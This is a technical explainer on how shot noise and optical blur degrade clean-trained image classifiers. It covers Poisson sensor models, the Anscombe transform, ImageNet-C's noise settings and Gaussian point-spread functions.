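# How photon noise and optical blur reduce the accuracy of image classifiers trained on clean images

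## Clean training images, degraded test images

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Most classifiers learn from sharp, well-lit photographs, and they make more mistakes when pictures of the same kinds of object are noisy or blurred. Noise is random variation in the brightness of individual pixels, while blur spreads light from each point of the scene over neighbouring pixels. When the noise or blur is moderate, a person can usually name the object as readily as in a clean picture.

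In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) tested VGG-16, then one of the leading classifiers, on a photograph of a cat, which it correctly labelled "Persian cat". When they blurred the photograph slightly, spreading each point of light into a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spot with a standard deviation σ of 2 pixels, the label changed to "toy poodle". When they instead added Gaussian noise, a random number drawn from a bell curve for each colour value of each pixel, the label changed to "chow-chow". The label stayed correct under JPEG compression and low contrast. The strength of the noise is slightly unclear, because the caption gives a variance of 50, or a standard deviation s of about 7, while the paper's experiments used values of s from 10 to 100.

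### What a classifier learns

VGG-16 is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The network outputs a probability for each category and chooses the category with the highest. It is trained on pictures that people have labelled. The training program compares the network's probabilities with the labels, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the weights reflect whatever regularities in the training pictures separate one label from another. If fine fur texture separates Persian cats from poodles in those pictures, training does nothing to discourage the network from relying on it, even though a slight blur would erase it. Dodge and Karam suspected that lost texture explained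 much of the drop in accuracy from blur.

Classifiers are usually trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and 50,000 more for validation. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the network's first answer matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the first five answers, which is useful because many photographs contain more than one object. The photographs in such collections are mostly good, because people tend to take several shots and upload the best (*Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, 2016). A clean-trained classifier is a network whose training images contained no deliberately added noise or blur.

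Most of the networks that researchers have tested are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network, such as VGG-16 or the later ResNet family, slides small grids of weights across the image, so it looks for the same patterns at every position. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses their contents to compute how much each patch should influence the others.

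Many convolutional networks also contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the activations (the numbers passed from one layer to the next). During training, such a layer subtracts the activations' mean over the current batch of images and divides by their standard deviation. It also stores running averages of the means and variances, called the batch normalization statistics, for use after training. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, observe that these statistics describe the training images, so the rescaling can be wrong for corrupted images, and the error can affect every later layer.

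Dodge and Karam found that all four convolutional networks they tested on 10,000 ImageNet pictures lost accuracy when the images were degraded. With noise of s = 90, accuracy averaged below 20 percent, although people could still recognise the objects easily. Those networks are now a decade old, and later ones do much better. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on 142 million unlabelled images, with a one-layer classifier attached. Its ImageNet accuracy was 86.6 percent on clean images, 85.7 percent under Gaussian noise and 82.2 percent under defocus blur. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, fell from 68.4 percent to 66.0 under noise and 60.1 under blur. Within the CLIP family, vision transformers produced steadier outputs than ResNets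 of similar size under every perturbation in the study.

These two experiments differ too much to measure a decade's progress. Liu and colleagues report averages over a range of strengths, and the strongest settings presumably reduce accuracy by more than the average. They also did not test photon noise. Still, both of the newer models lose accuracy on degraded images, and defocus blur reduced it more than Gaussian noise did at the strengths tested.

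### Convolution and spatial frequency

Blurring is a case of convolution. A program replaces each pixel by a weighted average of that pixel and its neighbours, with the same weights everywhere. Along a single row of pixels,

$$x'_i = \sum_j k_j \, x_{i-j},$$

where $x$ is the original row, $x'$ the blurred one and $k$ the list of weights, or kernel. Convolutional networks perform essentially the same operation, except that training sets the weights and some of them may be negative.

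A striped pattern shows how blurring removes fine detail. In this example, the stripes alternate between a brightness of 200 and a brightness of 100, and the kernel gives half of the weight to the pixel itself and a quarter to the neighbour on each side. If each stripe is one pixel wide, a bright pixel becomes ½ × 200 + ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 100 = 150. A dark pixel becomes ½ × 100 + ¼ × 200 + ¼ × 200, which is also 150, so the image turns an even grey with no trace of where the stripes were. If each stripe is eight pixels wide, the same kernel changes only the two pixels that meet at each boundary, to 175 and 125, and the pattern survives with softer edges.

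Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles per pixel. The one-pixel stripes have a frequency of ½, the highest a pixel grid can hold, and the eight-pixel stripes have a frequency of 1/16. Any image, including a photograph, is a sum of smooth stripe patterns of many frequencies and directions. The outline of the cat consists largely of low frequencies and its fur of high ones. A Gaussian blur has weights proportional to $e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2\sigma^2}$, where $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical distances from the central pixel. Increasing σ removes progressively coarser detail. *Paradox in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is one of many studies that apply Gaussian blur to test images.

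Noise and blur affect images differently. *DeepCorrect* (2017), which tested networks on both, calls them conflicting distortions because Gaussian blur removes high-frequency features such as edges and contours. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel adds variation at every frequency. Photographs usually have less contrast in their fine detail than in their broad shapes, so noise obscures the fine detail first. Blur therefore removes detail that the network may depend on, while noise both obscures such detail and adds false detail. There is no obvious reason why a network that tolerates one should tolerate the other.

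### Covariate shift and its neighbours

Both degradations fit a single description. Let $x$ be a clean image, $y$ its label and $x'$ the degraded image. A corruption turns $x$ into $x'$ and carries the label over unchanged. In general the operation is random,

$$x' \sim q(x' \mid x),$$

where $q$ gives the probability of each degraded image for a given clean one. Two noisy exposures of the same motionless cat will differ, because chance enters each of them separately. Blur of a fixed width is the special case in which $q$ allows only one result. The label plays no part in $q$: a sensor adds no extra noise to an image because the animal in it is a cat.

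If clean images and their labels follow a source distribution $p_s(x, y)$, then the degraded images and the same labels follow a target distribution

$$p_t(x', y) = \int q(x' \mid x)\, p_s(x, y)\, dx.$$

The integral sums over every clean image with label $y$ that could have produced $x'$, weighting each by how common it is and how likely it was to turn into $x'$. Integrating over all $x'$ then gives $p_t(y) = p_s(y)$. For example, if a tenth of the images showed a cat before the corruption, a tenth still do afterward.

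Machine learning has a standard term for a change of inputs that leaves the meaning of each input alone. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a collection that MIT Press published in 2009, define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the inputs alone, while the probability of each output given the input stays the same. ("Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable.) In symbols,

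$$p_s(x) \neq p_t(x), \qquad p_s(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x).$$

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes between training and use, but the probability of each label given an image stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of an online textbook, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and must then do so in cartoons. It also explains why some assumption about what stays the same is necessary. Without one, every cat might become a "dog" and every dog a "cat" while the pictures stayed the same, and no method could detect the swap from the pictures. Schneider and colleagues treat corrupted photographs as a case of covariate shift, with clean images as the source and corrupted ones as the target. The label probabilities may not stay exactly the same under noise and blur, because different clean images can give the same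 degraded one.

Covariate shift can reduce a classifier's accuracy even though the right answer for each input stays the same. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues report an argument from a chapter by Amos Storkey that covariate shift is not an issue for a model whose conditional probabilities are true. A trained network only approximates those probabilities, however, and its training data constrain the approximation only around the images they contain. A classifier trained on clean images has seen few or no grainy or blurred ones, so its answers on them are extrapolations.

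In label shift, the reverse case, the proportions of the categories change while the images within each category look the same as before. During an epidemic, for instance, one diagnosis becomes more common although its symptoms stay the same. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls this "prior probability shift" and counts it, with covariate shift, as one of the two most important forms of dataset shift. A corruption changes how every category looks without changing the proportions. Both changes can happen together, as when a wildlife camera records noisier pictures and more foxes at night than by day.

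Corruptions also differ from adversarial perturbations. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define an adversarial image as a clean image with a small distortion that someone has crafted to confuse a classifier. Crafting it means searching for the pattern of pixel changes that does the most damage. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Larger is not Better*, add that such a pattern depends on knowledge of a specific model and is normally too faint to see, whereas common corruptions are visible and do not depend on which model receives the image. Photon noise may push an image towards the wrong category, but only by chance.

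### Average and worst-case accuracy

This difference leads to two measures of robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption robustness of a classifier $f$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of clean images with their labels and $C$ is a set of corruptions, each weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the real world. The inner term is ordinary accuracy on images that have undergone corruption $c$. The outer term averages over corruptions. Adversarial robustness is worst-case accuracy: an image counts as correct only if the classifier gives the right answer for every distortion $\delta$ smaller than some budget $b$,

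$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\| < b\big).$$

A classifier can score well on the first measure and close to zero on the second, because an image fails the second if even one pattern among billions causes a misclassification.

The weakness of an average is that it depends on the mix of corruptions. Suppose a classifier reaches 75 percent accuracy under slight blur and 25 percent under heavy noise. With equal weights, its corruption robustness is 50 percent. But the useful figure is 75 percent for a camera that works in daylight and is only ever slightly out of focus, and 25 percent for one that works by moonlight. ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built on this definition, sets the mix by convention, using a fixed list of corruptions in equal proportions.

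Wang and colleagues use "robust" in a second sense, to mean that a model's performance does not fall much from its level on clean images. The two senses can rank the same models differently. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) compared convolutional networks and vision transformers on microscope images of cells. The vision transformers were the most accurate on both clean and blurred images, but they also lost accuracy fastest as the blur increased. A vision transformer is probably still the better choice for a blurry microscope because it classifies more images correctly, though it could lose that advantage under blur stronger than the paper tested.

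### Where noise and blur occur

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts degradations by the stage at which they arise: the environment, the sensor and optics, the camera's processing software, or the later transfer of the file. Photon noise and lens blur both belong to the sensor and optics. Images that look similar can have different causes. Noise-reduction software can also soften an image, but that softness depends on the program's settings, while defocus depends on the aperture and the object's distance. Becker and colleagues warn that a system that copes with a benchmark's Gaussian blur may still fail under real defocus.

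Low light is the most familiar source of photon noise, and photos taken in it with a cheap camera are often blurred too. *Dirty Pixels* (2017) simulated the rear camera of a Nexus 5 phone at light levels from moonlight to ordinary indoor lighting, with the blur its lens produces at the centre of the picture, off the axis and at the edge. It applied each combination of light level and blur to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and tested Inception-v4, a leading convolutional network of the time, on the degraded images. In the darkest setting with the edge blur, the network's accuracy was almost 60 percent lower in relative terms than on the original images, so an accuracy of 80 percent would fall to a little over 32 percent. Liu and colleagues tested newer models on noise and defocus only separately, so their results do not show how far the combined loss has shrunk.

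Microscopists often keep light low on purpose, accepting noisier images because strong illumination bleaches fluorescent dyes and can damage living cells. Even a perfect objective also blurs the image by spreading each point of light into a small disc. Blur can enter before or after software shrinks the image to the size that a network accepts. The 2026 study of cell images matched the blur to the same scale in both cases and found only a modest difference between them. Astronomers have less choice about the light, because a distant galaxy may deliver few photons even in a long exposure. For telescopes on the ground, turbulence in the air also blurs every star.

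Lenses also wear with age. *Environment and Distribution Shift* mentions traffic cameras whose images gradually deteriorate as a result, though it lists them under slowly changing tasks, not covariate shift. Schneider and colleagues mention dirt that builds up on the cameras of factory inspection systems. Both faults persist, so a classifier receives thousands of consecutive images with nearly the same degradation.

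## Photon-counting noise

In a dim scene, a camera pixel may catch only a few photons during an exposure. Photons arrive at random moments, even under a steady lamp, and the resulting variation in a pixel's value is called shot noise. Shot noise arises before any electronics or software acts on the picture, so a better camera can collect more of the light but cannot make the photons arrive at regular intervals.

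### From random arrivals to the Poisson formula

Suppose that a pixel detects λ photons per exposure on average. Divide the exposure into $n$ intervals so short that none of them ever holds two photons. Each interval then brings one photon with probability λ/n, regardless of what happened in the others, and the probability of exactly $k$ photons in the whole exposure is

$$\binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{\lambda}{n}\right)^{k}\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{n}\right)^{n-k}.$$

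As the intervals shrink and $n$ grows, $\binom{n}{k}/n^k$ approaches $1/k!$ and the last factor approaches $e^{-\lambda}$. The limit is the Poisson distribution,

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^{k} e^{-\lambda}}{k!}.$$

At λ = 1, a pixel detects no photons 37 percent of the time, one photon 37 percent, two photons 18 percent, and three or more 8 percent. A picture of an evenly lit wall at this light level looks like scattered dots, with more than a third of the pixels black.

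The same construction gives the variance. A single interval contributes (λ/n)(1 − λ/n), and because the intervals are independent, their variances add up to λ(1 − λ/n), which approaches λ. The variance of the count therefore equals its mean, and its standard deviation is √λ. The signal-to-noise ratio, the mean divided by the standard deviation, is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\lambda}} = \sqrt{\lambda}.$$

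With an average of 1 photon, the typical error is 1 photon, as large as the signal. With 100 photons, the error is 10, or 10 percent of the signal, and with 10,000 it is 100, or 1 percent. Doubling the signal-to-noise ratio takes four times as much light.

Sensors miss some of the photons that reach them. If a pixel detects each photon with the same probability, its count still follows the Poisson formula, with a smaller λ. Researchers therefore often state light levels in photons per pixel, the average number that a pixel detects during one exposure. Gnanasambandam and Chan (2020), in *Image Classification in the Dark using Quanta Image Sensors*, prefer this unit to lux, the usual unit of illumination, because the count also depends on the exposure time and the size of the sensor. They compare the Keck telescope, which has a 10-metre aperture, with an iPhone camera, which has a 4.5-millimetre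 aperture. The telescope's aperture has about five million times the area, so it produces a far cleaner picture in the same dim light.

The sum of independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, with a mean equal to the sum of their means. Adding four neighbouring pixels that average 25 photons each therefore gives the same statistics as one pixel that averages 100. This raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 5 to 10 but lowers the resolution. In *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise*, Azzari, Borges and Foi (2018) use this property to explain why a Gaussian with mean and variance λ approximates the Poisson distribution when λ is large, because a large count is a sum of many small independent ones. They find the approximation relatively good already at λ = 5.

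Shot noise varies in strength from pixel to pixel, but it is equally strong at every spatial frequency. Azzari and colleagues show that the noise variance at any frequency is the sum of the variances of all pixels, which for shot noise is the expected number of photons in the whole picture.

### Read noise at one photon per pixel

A pixel converts the photons it detects into electrons, and circuits then measure the accumulated charge. The measurement adds read noise, a roughly Gaussian error that does not depend on the light. Engineers state its standard deviation in electrons, so it compares directly with the photon count. Variances of independent errors add, which makes the signal-to-noise ratio of a pixel with read noise $s_r$

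$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\lambda + s_r^2}}.$$

Gnanasambandam and Chan used a quanta image sensor, a chip designed to count single photons, with a read noise of 0.25 electrons. They put the read noise of a conventional high-end camera in 2020 at more than 2 electrons. At one photon per pixel, the total variance is 1 + 0.06 for the quanta sensor and 1 + 4 for a conventional sensor with a read noise of exactly 2 electrons. The signal-to-noise ratios are 0.97 and 0.45, and the conventional sensor needs about 2.5 photons per pixel to reach 0.97. At 100 photons per pixel, the ratios are nearly equal, at 10.0 and 9.8.

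When software rounds each low-light reading to the nearest whole number of electrons, the count is correct about 95 percent of the time with the quanta sensor and about 20 percent with the conventional one. Even correct counts contain shot noise, because photons arrive at random. Chi, Gnanasambandam and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Low-light Imaging with Quanta Image Sensors*, simulated an ideal sensor with no electronic noise at 0.25 photons per pixel, and its image was still full of shot noise.

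Heat can also free electrons in the sensor, even without light. This dark current adds a small Poisson count. The two papers on the quanta sensor give it as 0.068 and 0.0068 electrons per pixel per second, so one of the figures probably has a misplaced decimal point. Even the higher rate adds less than 0.01 electrons per pixel in a tenth of a second. Azzari and colleagues warn that thermal noise can dominate in low light in ordinary consumer cameras, which have no cooling.

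### The Poisson-Gaussian sensor model

Image files do not hold electrons. They hold brightness values on a fixed scale, here from 0 for black to 1 for white. If $y$ is the brightness that a pixel would have without noise, the Poisson-Gaussian model gives the recorded value as

$$z = a\,p + n, \qquad p \sim \text{Poisson}(y/a), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, b).$$

Here $p$ is the photon count, $a$ is the brightness that each detected photon adds, and $n$ is Gaussian read noise with variance $b$. The mean of $z$ is $y$, and its variance is

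$$\operatorname{var}(z) = a\,y + b,$$

a straight line in $y$. The slope comes from the photons and the intercept from the electronics. The model is still in use: *RPG-VST* (2026), a method for removing noise from raw sensor data, fits separate values of $a$ and $b$ to each colour of the sensor's filter mosaic.

A converter then rounds the value to one of a limited number of levels. The rounding error is roughly uniform over one step, so its variance is one-twelfth of the squared step. This error is usually negligible. On a 10-bit scale, which has 1,024 levels, its standard deviation is about 0.0003.

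Finally, the camera clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Azzari and colleagues base their treatment of clipping on Foi et al. (2008) and Foi (2009). They tested the model on 30 raw exposures of a still scene, taken with a Samsung sensor of the kind used in the Galaxy S8 phone. From a single exposure they estimated $a$ = 0.0043 and $b$ = 0.000058. If each count in the model is one detected photon, white corresponds to about 232 photons, and the read noise is about 1.8 electrons. The table compares the variance they measured across the 30 exposures, for pixels of four brightnesses, with $ay + b$.

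| Mean brightness | Measured variance | $ay + b$ | Noise relative to brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | over 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 12% |
| 0.7 | 0.0029 | 0.0031 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 0.0024 | 0.0042 | 5% |

In the first three rows, the measured variance agrees well with the prediction, considering that the parameters come from one exposure. In the last row, it is little more than half the prediction because clipping cuts off the upper part of the noise.

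Clipping also biases the mean. When a pixel is nearly white, noise cannot push its value above 1 but can still lower it, so the average is too dark. Near black, the average is too bright. *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs* (2017) documents this effect for a Nexus 6P phone at a high sensitivity setting and notes that averaging many noisy exposures therefore does not recover the true brightness near the limits. Clipping also makes the noise look weaker. According to *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)* (2026), when Gaussian noise falls on a perfectly black pixel, clipping removes the negative errors, which halves the mean squared error and makes the noise look 29 percent weaker.

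### Bright areas, dark areas and the Anscombe transform

The table also shows why descriptions of where shot noise is worst can seem to conflict. The standard deviation of shot noise rises with the square root of the brightness, so bright areas have the largest absolute errors and dark areas have the largest relative errors. Between the first and third rows, the brightness increases 28-fold while the standard deviation roughly quadruples. Relative error matters more for telling a dark cat from a dark sofa, because the two surfaces differ by only a small amount of light.

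Changing variance is also a practical nuisance. Many noise-removal programs assume Gaussian noise of equal strength everywhere, and *Megapixel Photon-Counting Color Imaging using Quanta Image Sensor* (2019) notes that this rules out using them directly on photon counts. The usual remedy is a formula that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1948,

$$A(k) = 2\sqrt{k + \tfrac{3}{8}}.$$

A square root evens out the noise because it compresses large numbers more than small ones. Near a count of λ, its slope is 1/(2√λ), so an error of typical size √λ becomes an error of about ½ at any count, and the transform's factor of 2 brings it to 1. For example, one standard deviation on either side of 100 photons is 90 to 110, which the transform maps to 19.0 and 21.0. For 10,000 photons, the range is 9,900 to 10,100, which it maps to 199.0 and 201.0, also 2 apart.

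The constant ⅜ improves the result at moderate counts. *Reconstruction Error Bounds for Compressed Sensing under Poisson or Poisson-Gaussian Noise* (2017) quotes an expansion for a general constant $d$,

$$\operatorname{var}\!\left(\sqrt{k+d}\right) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{3-8d}{32\lambda} + \mathcal{O}(\lambda^{-2}),$$

where the last term stands for corrections that shrink as 1/λ². Setting $d$ = ⅜ makes the middle term zero. For sensors with read noise, a generalized version applies to the recorded value $z$,

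$$T(z) = \frac{2}{a}\sqrt{a z + \tfrac{3}{8}a^2 + b}.$$

*Optimal DN encoding for CCD detectors* (2009), a paper on compressing astronomical images, credits this version to Murtagh and colleagues (1995). This version works only as well as the estimates of $a$ and $b$. *RPG-VST* shows that wrong values leave noise whose strength still changes with brightness.

Both versions of the Anscombe transform fail when photons are very scarce. *Source detection using a 3D sparse representation* (2009), a paper on gamma-ray images, considers the transform reliable from about 10 counts upward. *BMND* (2026) works through the extreme cases. With no light, the count is always 0, so the transformed value has zero variance. With an average of one photon, the mean of the squared transformed value is 5.5, which gives a variance of about 0.72. Azzari and Foi (2016) also found the transform inaccurate below one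 count per pixel and designed an iterative denoising method for that range.

### Shot noise in ImageNet-C

Tests of classifiers rarely use real low-light photographs. They add noise to clean ones by computer, and ImageNet-C, the benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich, includes shot noise among its corruptions. YAMLE, a machine-learning library, contains a version of the benchmark's code adapted to several image sizes. The operation takes one line. For a brightness $x$ between 0 and 1, the program draws a Poisson count with mean $cx$, divides it by $c$, and clips the result:

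$$x' = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\text{Poisson}(c\,x)}{c}\right).$$

The constant $c$ is the expected number of photons in a white pixel, so a smaller $c$ means a darker scene and more noise. Before clipping, the noisy pixel value has mean $x$ and standard deviation $s = \sqrt{x/c}$. The benchmark has five preset severities, each with its own value of $c$. The 32 × 32 pixel images in the companion benchmark CIFAR-10-C get much milder noise than large images.

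| Severity | $c$, large images | $s$ at mid-grey | Mean of white after clipping | $c$, CIFAR-10-C | $s$ at mid-grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 250 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 100 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 75 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 50 | 0.10 |

At mid-grey, the strongest noise in CIFAR-10-C is thus about as strong as the weakest in ImageNet-C, so the same severity number refers to different noise levels in the two datasets. For images 64 pixels wide, the code uses intermediate values of $c$, from 250 down to 15.

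Severity 5 on large images shows how much the clipping matters. A mid-grey pixel, with $x$ = 0.5, has an expected count of 1.5. Its value before clipping has a standard deviation of √(0.5/3) = 0.41. The probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 photons are 0.22, 0.33 and 0.25, which leaves 0.19 for 3 or more, and clipping turns all of those higher counts into 1. The mean after clipping is therefore

$$\frac{1}{3}(0.33) + \frac{2}{3}(0.25) + 1\,(0.19) \approx 0.47.$$

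For a white pixel the expected count is 3, and the same calculation gives a mean of 0.78. A dark pixel with $x$ = 0.1 almost never reaches 3 photons, so its mean stays at 0.10. The corruption darkens the image as well as adding noise, and it reduces contrast among the bright tones, shrinking the average gap between white and mid-grey from 0.50 to 0.31. It also limits each colour value to four levels, 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. A classifier that fails at severity 5 may be failing partly because of these changes, and its accuracy score alone does not distinguish their effect from that of random variation.

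The code also leaves out read noise, which would matter at such low counts. Suppose software shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels across to 250, so each final pixel combines 256 sensor pixels. If a white pixel in the small picture has only 3 photons, each sensor pixel detected about 0.01 on average. A read noise of 2 electrons per sensor pixel would combine to 32 electrons over the group, far more than the shot noise of 1.7. Even the quanta sensor's 0.25 electrons would combine to 4. Severity 5 therefore makes more sense as a strength of artificial noise than as a light level that a phone might encounter.

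Another simplification concerns the meaning of the brightness values. Ordinary image files do not store amounts of light. Their standard encoding, sRGB, applies a curve known as gamma that gives dark tones a larger share of the scale. Converting a stored value $x$ back to a fraction of the light in a white pixel takes, for all but the darkest tones,

$$L = \left(\frac{x + 0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4}.$$

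A stored mid-grey value of 0.5 represents 21 percent of the light intensity of white. At $c$ = 3, its expected photon count should be 0.64, but the benchmark uses 1.5 because it treats the stored value as light intensity. For a dark tone stored as 0.1, the benchmark's expected count is about ten times too high.

A camera applies the gamma curve to the noise as well as the signal. This curve is close to a square root, so it acts much like the Anscombe transform and makes shot noise nearly even across the stored picture. With $c$ = 500, the mildest setting for CIFAR-10-C, and no clipping, drawing the photons in linear light and then encoding the result gives a standard deviation of about 0.020 at white, 0.022 at mid-grey and 0.030 at a stored value of 0.1. The benchmark gives 0.045, 0.032 and 0.014 at the same levels, so it puts too much noise in the bright areas and too little in the shadows.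 Real cameras also adjust colours and contrast, which alters the noise further. *Practical Noise Simulation for RGB Images* (2022) found that noise parameters measured on raw data do not hold after conversion to sRGB, and estimated new ones from smartphone pictures.

### A different formula under the same name

Other studies use the term "Poisson noise" for a different operation. Pandya, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *SIDDA*, a method for adapting a classifier to unlabelled images, tested it on simulated pictures with added noise. The formula printed in their paper is

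$$I'(u,v) = I(u,v) + \text{Poisson}\!\left(\frac{\langle I\rangle}{S} - \langle I\rangle\right),$$

where $I(u,v)$ is the brightness at one pixel, ⟨I⟩ is the average over the image, and $S$ is what the paper calls the signal-to-noise ratio. They set $S$ to 0.05 for pictures of simple shapes and of handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds, and to 0.2 for simulated stars and galaxies.

In this formula, the Poisson rate depends on the average brightness of the image, so black and white pixels get noise of the same strength. Counts are never negative, so the noise also brightens the image, whereas clipping in ImageNet-C darkens it. Adding ⟨I⟩ to the Poisson rate gives the noisy image's average brightness, ⟨I⟩/S. $S$ is therefore the share of that brightness that comes from the original image, not a mean divided by a standard deviation. At $S$ = 0.05, the added counts supply 95 percent of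 the brightness.

The closest physical counterpart is a uniform background, such as the glow of the night sky over a faint galaxy, whose photon counts fluctuate equally at every pixel. The formula omits the shot noise of the galaxy's own light, but this omission matters little when the sky is much brighter. As printed, the formula also makes the noise stronger or weaker relative to the picture depending on the units of brightness. With $S$ = 0.05 and an average brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the Poisson rate is 9.5 and its standard deviation is about six times the average brightness. On a scale from 0 to 255, the same picture has an average brightness of 127.5, the rate is about 2,400, and the standard deviation is about 0.4 times the average brightness. Pandya and colleagues say they normalized the noise in the shape pictures relative to the original signal, so their code may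 not follow the printed formula exactly. They also caution that their simulated degradations do not capture all the complexities of real noise.

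## Optical blur and the Gaussian point-spread function

Before light reaches the sensor, it passes through a lens and often through a long stretch of air, and both spread it out. The image an optical system makes of a single point of light is its point-spread function, or PSF. Astronomers can measure the PSF directly from the spot a telescope records for a star, because most stars are so distant that they are effectively points of light.

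A scene consists of many such points. Each one produces a copy of the PSF, scaled by its brightness, and the light adds up where the copies overlap. If the PSF has the same shape everywhere in the picture, the result is a convolution in two dimensions,

$$x'(u,v) = \sum_{a,b} G(a,b)\; x(u-a,\, v-b),$$

where $G(a,b)$ is the share of a point's light that lands $a$ columns and $b$ rows away from its proper place. The shares add up to 1, so blur moves light around without changing the total. The Gaussian PSF, which Pandya and colleagues used to blur some of their test images, is

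$$G(a,b) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\, e^{-(a^2+b^2)/2\sigma^2}.$$

About 39 percent of the light lands within σ of the centre and 86 percent within 2σ. Astronomers usually state the width of a PSF as its full width at half maximum (FWHM), the distance across the spot between the points where the brightness is half that of the peak. For a Gaussian, the brightness halves at a radius of $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2}$, so

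$$\text{FWHM} = 2\sqrt{2\ln 2}\;\sigma \approx 2.355\,\sigma.$$

Two successive Gaussian blurs are equivalent to a single one whose squared width is the sum of their squared widths. The same rule applies to blurring a galaxy with a Gaussian profile. If the galaxy's width is 3 pixels along one axis and 1 pixel along the other, a blur of σ = 2 pixels increases these widths to √13 ≈ 3.6 and √5 ≈ 2.2 pixels, so the ratio of length to width falls from 3 to 1.6. Trujillo, Aguerri and colleagues describe this rounding in images taken through the atmosphere in *The effects of seeing on Sérsic profiles. II. The Moffat PSF*. The rounding makes it harder for a classifier to tell round galaxies from cigar-shaped ones, two of the six categories in the galaxy images that Pandya and colleagues used.

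### How much contrast survives

Convolution with a symmetric PSF leaves a smooth stripe pattern at the same frequency and changes only its contrast. For stripes of the form $\cos(2\pi f u)$, where $f$ is the spatial frequency,

$$\int G(a)\cos\big(2\pi f(u-a)\big)\,da = \cos(2\pi f u)\int G(a)\cos(2\pi f a)\,da,$$

because the sine terms on the two sides of the centre cancel. The integral on the right is the fraction of contrast that survives. Its size at each frequency is the modulation transfer function (MTF), which for a Gaussian PSF is

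$$\text{MTF}(f) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}.$$

At σ = 1 pixel, stripes that repeat every four pixels ($f$ = 0.25) keep 29 percent of their contrast. The finest stripes, which repeat every two pixels ($f$ = 0.5), keep 0.7 percent. Contrast falls to half at $f$ = 0.187/σ, or for stripes that repeat about every 5.3σ pixels. At σ = 6 pixels, that is about every 32 pixels.

### Where a Gaussian is a fair approximation

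Light spreads by diffraction as it passes through an aperture, so a perfect lens with a round aperture turns a point into the Airy pattern, a bright central disc surrounded by faint rings. *Subnanometer Accuracy of Surface Characterization by Reflected-Light Differential Interference Microscopy* (2022) compares this pattern with a Gaussian of width

$$\sigma = 0.21 \times \frac{\text{wavelength}}{\text{NA}},$$

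where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens accepts. On a scale where 1 means identical shapes, the overlap between the two is 0.9954. The bright centre dominates this score, however, because the calculation multiplies the two intensities together. The rings hold about 16 percent of the light in an Airy pattern, while the matching Gaussian puts only about 1 percent beyond the first dark ring. A Gaussian therefore overstates the contrast of fairly coarse detail. At a quarter of the highest frequency that the lens can transmit, the true MTF is 69 percent and the Gaussian's is 81 percent.

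For green light and a microscope objective with an NA of 1.4, the formula gives a σ of about 74 nanometres. For a phone lens at f/1.8, it gives about 0.4 micrometres, less than half the width of a one-micrometre pixel. Diffraction alone therefore blurs a phone photograph only slightly, and visible blur usually has another cause, such as poor focus or movement.

Microscopists often use a Gaussian because it is convenient and close to the true PSF. According to *Localization microscopy* (2020), a review of methods that pinpoint single fluorescent molecules, the practice began when the simpler formula saved valuable computing time. Fitting a Gaussian to a spot also gives its width and total brightness directly. In *Gaussian approximations of fluorescence microscope point-spread function models* (2007), Zhang, Zerubia and Olivo-Marin found that Gaussians approximated the PSF very accurately in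 two dimensions for all three types of microscope they studied. In three dimensions, no Gaussian was accurate for the wide-field microscope, which collects light from the whole depth of the specimen at once. But the fit was nearly perfect for a laser-scanning confocal microscope, which uses a pinhole to block out-of-focus light, at typical pinhole sizes.

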